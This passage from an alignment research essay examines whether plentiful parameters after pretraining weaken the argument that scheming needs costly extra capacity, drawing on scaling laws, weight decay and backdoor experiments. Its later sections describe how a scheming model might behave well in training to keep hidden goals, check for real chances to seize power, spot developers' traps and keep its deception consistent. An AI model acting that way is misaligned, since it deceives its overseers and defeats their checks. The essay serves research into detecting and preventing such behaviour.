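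Researchers also disagree about whether RL only selects among skills a model already has. Akgül and colleagues cite work by Yue and colleagues (2025), in which base models given enough attempts solved more problems than their RL-trained versions. They also cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that RL brings real gains only on problems at the edge of a model's competence. That edge can move during training, so a long run could build skills that the original model lacked. In a reply to Toby Ord's analysis of inference costs, Epoch AI argues that RL can let a model do things it could not have done before, however much computation it used while answering. Epoch AI also calls the public data on how RL scales thin.

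None of the small-update experiments tested a long run of this kind. A useful test would repeat a frontier-scale agent run with adapters of several sizes and find the size below which performance on the hardest tasks falls. RL would need very little capacity if rank-1 adapters matched larger ones even on tasks the base model had never solved, but a significant amount if the required size kept growing with the length of the run.

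### Why larger models still gain more

RL tends to work better when it starts from a better pretrained model. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor's researchers report that lower pretraining loss led to better performance after RL. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, the model size that gave the highest reward increased with the total compute budget.

Larger models also start with more knowledge and skill, which could explain these results even if RL is not short of parameters. In the same study, among models with 20 million parameters, those pretrained on more tokens had a higher estimated limit to their reward under RL. If RL had lacked capacity, the extra pretraining should have lowered that limit by leaving less room. Springer and colleagues found that overtrained models were harder to fine-tune, which suggests that pretraining can use up capacity,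 but their experiments used supervised training, and the damage may have had other causes.

A larger model also uses more compute for each token, so a fixed RL budget covers fewer attempts or updates (Wilhelm, 2026, *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*). Still, RL can be effective in both smaller and larger models. On a software engineering test, it raised the score of Xiaomi's 310-billion-parameter Flash model from 48.7 to 65.7 and that of its trillion-parameter Pro model from 58.4 to 72.6. Flash gained more for $0.9 million than Pro did for $2.6 million, though Pro still scored higher.

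Some practitioners think of capacity as a limit. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an account of a conversation with two engineers, argues for a specialised model on the grounds that weights have finite capacity and that devoting all of it to software engineering makes the model better and more efficient. This may well be true of a model small enough to be cheap to run. But a specialised model also gets more training on its one subject, so its success doesn't show that other subjects had been taking up needed capacity.

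### The room left after pretraining

Even a full network can store new information by overwriting what it stored earlier. When Tan and colleagues trained all the weights of a small model pretrained on Wikipedia text, it stored 3.95 bits of random data per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues had measured 3.83 bits in models trained from scratch at the same precision. Pretraining had not reduced how much later training could store, so the random data presumably displaced much of what the model had learned about language.

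The capacity available during RL therefore depends on what the training protects. RL on mathematics problems alone does not directly penalise a model for forgetting when a small town was founded, so some of that storage could be reused without lowering the reward. Training on a broad range of tasks protects more of the model's knowledge, as does the penalty some RL recipes include for moving too far from the original model.

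This weakens the competition for storage that the capacity-cost argument relies on. In a run of a billion pass-or-fail episodes, the RL tasks may need less than a thousandth of a large model's capacity, so a second policy would compete mainly with knowledge from pretraining. That competition would be stronger in a small overtrained network, where most stored knowledge is useful, than in a huge network that has not filled its capacity.

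Xiaomi froze the router of MiMo, a mixture-of-experts model, during RL to keep training stable. RL therefore could not set certain experts aside for a new behaviour by changing the router's weights, but it could still change which experts a token reaches by changing what earlier layers pass to the router.

### The effect of length limits

RL can also make computation scarce while storage remains plentiful. Developers usually cap the number of tokens in an attempt, and an attempt that reaches the cap may not produce an answer. This creates pressure against the extra reasoning a schemer does during a task (its "speed cost"), because a model that uses tokens to work out whether it is in training has fewer left for the task that earns the reward.

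*Budget Internalization* (2026) found that training under such a cap can teach a model to stop early even when it has room to continue. The paper trained Qwen3.5-4B using GRPO with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, then tested it on competition mathematics. After training on one set of hard problems, the model's accuracy within that limit was 41.3 percentage points higher than the base model's, but when both could use about 64,000 tokens, it was 22.3 points lower. Training on easier problems, where fewer attempts hit the cap, largely preserved the ability to use longer reasoning.

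Xiaomi's grader likewise steers MiMo towards shorter solutions. Such training discourages long deliberation of every kind, but it does not make a stored policy take up more parameters. A second policy that works from a simple learned cue, with no written reasoning, would be largely unaffected. Length limits might even make stored shortcuts more valuable, since a model with less room to reason in writing gains more from having the answer, or a quick way to it, already in its weights.

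## What a change in scarcity would do to the argument against scheming

A scheming model behaves well in training to keep, and later act on, goals that its trainers did not intend. One argument against expecting such models is that scheming requires a second policy, which uses up parameters. Having more parameters to spare weakens this argument only if the second policy would have used enough of them to influence training in the first place.

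### The size of the cost

The refitted Chinchilla law gives a rough estimate. Suppose a second policy takes up m of a dense model's N parameters and does nothing to help predict the next token. The main task then has only N − m parameters, and if m is a small part of N, the loss rises by about

ΔL ≈ m · α·A/N^(α + 1)

The table gives this increase in nats per token (nats are the natural-log units in which the law measures loss).

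| Parameters taken by the second policy | 8-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model | 1-trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.5 × 10^−6 | 4.0 × 10^−7 | 1.1 × 10^−8 |
| 1 billion | 8.2 × 10^−3 | 4.1 × 10^−4 | 1.1 × 10^−5 |

Giving up a million parameters would raise the smallest model's loss about 670 times as much as the largest model's, because a million parameters is 125 times as large a share of the smaller network and the parameter term in that network's loss is about 5.4 times as large.

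Training for longer does not change these costs unless parameters and data are coupled. *Skaling* tested predictions for models larger than those used for fitting, and its coupled law had a fifth to a third of the Chinchilla law's error.

The choice of constants hardly matters here, because Besiroglu and colleagues found significant errors in E and β but not in A and α. For a million parameters, the unrounded constants from 2022 give 7.5 × 10^−6 in the smallest model and 1.2 × 10^−8 in the largest. Extrapolating the law to a trillion parameters is a bigger problem.

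The biggest unknown is the size of the second policy. The million and the billion in the table are assumptions, and no experiment has measured how many parameters a schemer would need.

### Slack in training

Training may leave some slack, meaning small inefficiencies it is too weak to remove. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith questions whether training is sensitive to a saving of 0.0001% of the parameters. In a trillion-parameter model, that is a million parameters, which would change the loss by 1.1 × 10^−8 nats. He suspects that noise from other choices outweighs such differences, such as how much written reasoning a model can do or how early the developer stops training.

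The scaling law supports him on early stopping. For the trillion-parameter model, ending a 15-trillion-token run 15 million tokens early, a millionth of the run, would raise the loss as much as removing a million parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model's run would have to end about 10 billion tokens early for the same effect as removing a million of its parameters.

Random variation between runs can be far larger. Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model five times on 200 million tokens, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The losses had a standard deviation of about 0.008. That is roughly how much the loss would rise if the 8-billion-parameter model lost a billion parameters, and over 700,000 times the rise if the trillion-parameter model lost a million. *Straight to Zero* (2025) also trained a 111-million-parameter model five times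 and found very little variation, except where a high, constant learning rate made the loss spike. Frontier runs may vary less than Kim and colleagues' did, but they would have to vary enormously less for a developer to see the effect of a million parameters.

However, variation between runs shows only what a developer could detect by comparing finished models. Training adjusts the weights within a single run, where a small push in a constant direction can add up. Over 15 trillion tokens, 1.1 × 10^−8 nats per token comes to about 170,000 nats. An ideal Bayesian learner would compare possible networks by the probability each gave to the whole corpus, so it would overwhelmingly favor the network without the second policy. Some researchers treat training as approximate Bayesian sampling, but it would be surprising if the approximation were good enough to preserve a difference of one part in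 a hundred million.

The usual optimiser also makes the size of a push less important than its consistency. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, give the rule by which AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, updates each weight w:

w_t = (1 − ηλ) · w_(t−1) − η · m_t/(√v_t + ε)

Here the gradient is the direction and strength of the data's push on a weight, η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant. Since AdamW divides the average gradient by its typical size, a weak gradient that always points the same way can move a weight about as fast as a strong one. But if the weight also helps with the main task, that task's fluctuating gradients make v large, so the weak gradient moves the weight much less.

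Training may also put no pressure on the second policy's parameters. The Chinchilla law compares separately trained networks, while training changes one network's existing weights in small steps. Training will repurpose the second policy's parameters for the main task only if a small change to them lowers the loss. If the units that store the policy are inactive on ordinary text, small changes to their weights will usually not affect the loss at all. Training would then have no gradient towards using those parameters for the main task, even if the main task could make good use of them.

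Weight decay would still act on them. A weight with no gradient is multiplied by 1 − ηλ at each step, so it falls to about 37% of its original size after 1/(ηλ) steps. Wang and Aitchison began training a small language model with a learning rate (η) of 0.0006, and the usual weight decay (λ) is 0.1. At those values, the weight would fall to 37% after about 17,000 steps and to less than 1% after 80,000. Developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, which also slows the decay, so a policy that formed late would lose much less.

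A small push from the training data is enough to stop a weight from decaying. Under the AdamW rule, a weight keeps its size if the average gradient, divided by the typical gradient, equals λw, the decay coefficient times the weight. For a weight of 0.02 and a coefficient of 0.1, that ratio is only 0.002. Weight decay can therefore remove a policy that training never exercises, but it does little to remove one that helps even slightly with some of the training text.

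This pressure doesn't depend on whether parameters are scarce, because weight decay shrinks an unused weight in a huge network just as it does in a small one. Wang and Aitchison also found that the best decay time, measured in passes over the dataset, stays roughly constant as models and datasets grow. If developers followed that rule, old, unsupported updates would fade over about the same fraction of the dataset in large runs as in small ones.

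A change in scarcity matters most for second policies that raise the loss by close to the smallest amount that training can respond to. Suppose that amount were 10^−5 nats per token. Training would then select against policies of more than about 1.3 million parameters in the 8-billion-parameter model, but only against those of more than about 890 million in the trillion-parameter one. The change would therefore affect selection only for policies between those sizes, which training would select against in the smaller model but not in the larger one.

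### Whether unused behaviours fade

Experiments on small networks show that training can remove something a network has already learned. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) studied networks that first memorise their training examples and only much later learn the general rule, a pattern called grokking. They explain it as competition between two mechanisms inside the network, or circuits, that both give the right answers in training. Weight decay favours the more efficient circuit, which produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. On a large enough dataset, the general rule is more efficient because a memorising circuit has to grow with every new example.

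The theory also predicted that the process could run backwards. When Varma and colleagues took a network that had learned the rule and continued training it on a much smaller dataset, the network went back to memorising and its accuracy on new examples collapsed. The smaller dataset still fit the rule, but it made memorising more efficient. According to the theory, the strength of the weight decay doesn't affect the final amount of forgetting, as long as it isn't zero.

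Scheming could face similar competition. A schemer that behaves well to protect its goals gives the same answers in training as a model that simply behaves well, so weight decay should favour whichever needs smaller weights to give them. But it may weaken the other without removing it. In Varma and colleagues' simplified model, the less efficient circuit sometimes disappears and sometimes survives at reduced strength, depending on how quickly outputs grow with the weights. Their networks had also fitted the training data almost perfectly by the time the switch happened, whereas a language model trained on new text keeps making errors that produce much larger gradients.

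In-context learning, in which a model works out an answer from examples in its prompt, can also fade. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) found that it can appear during training and later disappear, as circuits that store answers in the weights take over. Applying weight decay only to the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the stored answers, reduced the fading, but applying it only to the attention layers did not. Weight decay can therefore preserve a behaviour by weakening the circuits that compete with it.

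*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) uses a simplified model in which in-context learning never fades without a penalty on large weights. With a penalty on the attention weights, it fades once the network has memorised its data well enough, because the remaining error is then too small to sustain the ability against the penalty. Both studies suggest that the effect of heavy weight decay on a second policy would depend on which weights store the policy and which store its competitors.

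Researchers have also trained language models to follow a rule only when a trigger appears in the prompt, which is closer to a second policy. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) used small adapters to add useful behaviours of this kind, which often survived further fine-tuning on general instructions but could weaken after fine-tuning on code. In some models, behaviours meant to improve safety were more fragile than the other behaviours. These tests imitate the modest updates developers make around deployment, so they don't show whether an unused behaviour would survive trillions of tokens of pretraining.

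A behaviour can also vanish from a model's answers without freeing the parameters that store it. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) cites evidence that attempts to make models forget something often suppress it near the output without erasing it, and that it can return after harmless fine-tuning. This is a problem for the capacity-cost argument, because if space were very scarce, training should have overwritten the unused content instead of only suppressing it.

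None of these experiments varied scarcity while keeping the behaviour the same. A direct test would teach the same triggered behaviour to models of several sizes early in pretraining, leave the trigger out of the remaining training data, and periodically test how well each model still responded to it. If the behaviour faded faster in capacity-bound models at the same weight decay and learning rate, that would be good evidence that scarce capacity pushes out unused behaviour. If it faded equally fast in all of them, weight decay or ordinary forgetting would be the better explanation.

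### How much a schemer can reuse

Even if training responds to tiny inefficiencies, a second policy may need little storage of its own. Carlsmith points out that any advanced model will need concepts such as honesty and reward, and a good understanding of its own training, whether or not it schemes. Training could lead the model to use this knowledge, and the planning ability its main task requires, for a different goal. The second policy might then need separate storage for little more than that goal and a condition for acting on it.

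This is plausible because reinforcement learning redirected a model's existing mathematical skills by training only 13 parameters. If a second policy needed only 13 parameters of its own, it would raise the 8-billion-parameter model's loss by about 10^−10 nats per token. But making better use of an existing mathematical skill is a much simpler change than scheming.

Some evidence that models reuse circuits comes from a study by Lasnier and colleagues, cited in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), of models that switch languages when a trigger appears. The attention heads that responded to the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally represent the output language, so the models had adapted existing circuits instead of forming separate ones. Language switching is a favourable case for reuse because the models could already write in both languages.

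Any reduction in performance from such behaviours is also hard to see in test scores. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) trained triggered behaviours into six models with about 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. On three standard benchmarks, every version stayed within one point of a comparison model without the behaviour. This rules out large reductions but is little evidence against small ones. Even if a behaviour took up a billion parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model, it would raise the model's loss by only 0.008 nats, which might not change a benchmark score by a whole point.

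Scheming also takes work that the main task may not require. Carlsmith thinks a sophisticated model could easily notice that behaving well in training serves its goals. Checking whether a chance to seize power is real looks much harder, especially if developers keep setting traps. He compares it to planning a coup in a surveillance state whose police constantly try to trick people into revealing themselves. Deception also takes work to keep consistent. A murderer has to invent an alibi and keep its details straight, while an innocent person only has to remember where they were.

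This work takes computation, but Carlsmith notes that it may take extra parameters too. A model can learn general skills such as spotting inconsistencies from ordinary text, so most of the extra computation and parameters would go toward applying those skills to its own situation reliably enough never to fall for a trap. A schemer that waited for an unmistakable opportunity would need less of both than one that secretly sabotaged its developers' work along the way.

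Belrose and Pope argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that even the shared machinery takes up a lot of a network's capacity. They quote Beren Millidge, who says that a planner able to pursue any goal must keep information that is irrelevant to its current task but might matter for another. A network specialised for one task can leave that information out. This is a good point about narrow systems, but it applies less to a frontier model, which has to keep most of this information anyway because its training covers so many tasks.

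When parameters are scarce, training more strongly favors sharing them, so a second policy could be smaller and closely mixed with the main task's circuits. Ordinary training would keep adjusting the shared parts, which might disrupt the policy, but it could not simply remove them because the main task would need them too.

### Scarce parameters and simpler goals

Scarcity could also favour scheming. The simplicity argument is that many different long-term goals would give a model a reason to behave well in training, so training can select a schemer whose goal takes very few parameters to store. A model that behaves well because it shares its trainers' aims needs a more specific goal, which may take more parameters.

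Carlsmith finds this most convincing when simplicity means using fewer parameters, because the saved parameters can do other useful work. The capacity-cost argument relies on the same mechanism. If scheming requires m_extra parameters of additional machinery and saves m_saved on the goal, its net cost is about

ΔL ≈ (m_extra − m_saved) · α·A/N^(α + 1)

Scarcity changes only the last factor, the value of each parameter, so it can make the net effect larger or smaller but can't change its direction. Scarcity discourages scheming if the extra machinery uses more parameters than the simpler goal saves, and encourages it if the machinery uses fewer.

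Carlsmith thinks the saving is tiny. If 1% of a trillion-parameter model stores 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each takes about a million parameters. A schemer without a concept of honesty could save at most that many, but it would need the concept to understand what its trainers want, so it could save only on the parameters that make the concept a goal. A model with 2^50 concepts, about a quadrillion, could label each one with 50 bits. At one bit per parameter, the simplest possible goal would save at most about 50 parameters, which would lower the loss by at most 6 × 10^−13 nats per token in the trillion-parameter model and 4 × 10^−10 in the 8-billion-parameter one.

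These numbers depend on a simple picture in which a network looks up goals in a list, and Carlsmith himself doubts it. Still, almost any machinery for recognising traps would need more than the 50 parameters saved. On his estimates, scarcity would count against scheming, if it had any effect.

Scheming could save more parameters if the alternative is a network with many separate habits. Carlsmith mentions that a model with many task-specific tastes and shortcuts might outperform one that works out each time why doing well serves a distant goal. He gives this little weight as an argument against scheming. If it is right, though, a network short of parameters might not have room for all those habits, and could do better with one goal and a general ability to plan. Plentiful parameters would then make the non-scheming solution easier to fit. This is speculative, but it is the most plausible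 way for scarcity to favour scheming by more than a trivial amount.

Belrose and Pope reject the simplicity argument altogether. They say that "simplicity" is ambiguous, and that if it means a short description in an efficient language, calling a schemer simple just restates that it is likely. They also argue that similar reasoning would wrongly predict overfitting. A network that memorised its training data could give the same answer to every other input, which is very simple, yet real networks usually generalise. The parallel is imperfect, because such a network would still have to store the training answers and a way to tell training inputs from new ones, while a network that had learned the general rule could need to store far less. Their objection about ambiguity is stronger, and it is a good reason to compare actual parameter counts where possible.

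One commenter on the essay replied that the simplest design might leave the goal unspecified and let chance determine it. On Carlsmith's account, this would still save only the 50 or so bits needed to name a goal.

Belrose and Pope also think training is biased against scheming for reasons other than a shortage of parameters. Deep networks behave partly like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to learn. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually with their inputs, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. If these biases are strong, they would remain in a network with plenty of spare parameters. But language models already learn to respond to small cues, such as a single "not" in an instruction, so the bias towards gradual change can't be very strong.

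### Storage and speed

Plentiful storage does much less to reduce the disadvantage a schemer faces from its extra reasoning. In an example from Carlsmith, this reasoning takes up 0.1% of a model's computation, a thousand times the share of parameters that a simpler goal might save.

Treating that as equivalent to removing 0.1% of a dense model's parameters gives a rough comparison. It would raise loss by about 6 × 10^−5 nats per token in the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.1 × 10^−5 in the trillion-parameter one. This speed penalty falls about fivefold between the two models, while the penalty for storing a million parameters falls 670-fold. The storage penalty falls more because a fixed amount of stored material takes up a smaller share of a larger network, whereas this calculation keeps the share of computation the same. If a fixed amount of reasoning also took up a smaller share of the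 larger model's computation, the speed penalty would fall by more than fivefold.

Mixture-of-experts models widen the gap further, because even if their extra parameters stored a second policy, the model would still need active parameters to detect when to act on it.

Carlsmith's best guess is that scheming's speed disadvantage outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal, though he thinks both could be too small to matter. Developers can increase the speed disadvantage without making storage scarce. They can put models under more time pressure, limit the computation available, require models to write plans that people can read, or set traps that take more thought to recognise. These measures make the model worse at its job if pushed too far. Raising the limit on reasoning length reduces the speed disadvantage.

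A scheming model can also trade storage for speed by storing the conclusion that it should behave well and reusing it, instead of working it out on every task. The stored conclusion would take up parameters, so this trade is easier when parameters are plentiful. It is also risky for the schemer, because training might then, as Carlsmith notes, keep the conclusion and remove the goal that led to it, leaving a model that simply behaves well.

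The result of checking for a chance to defect is much harder to store in advance, because it depends on the situation. A model could store a list of warning signs, but it would still have to compare them with what it was reading and decide whether the opportunity was real. In a network with storage to spare, this checking is probably the part of scheming that takes the most computation, and the amount depends on how convincing the developers' traps are.
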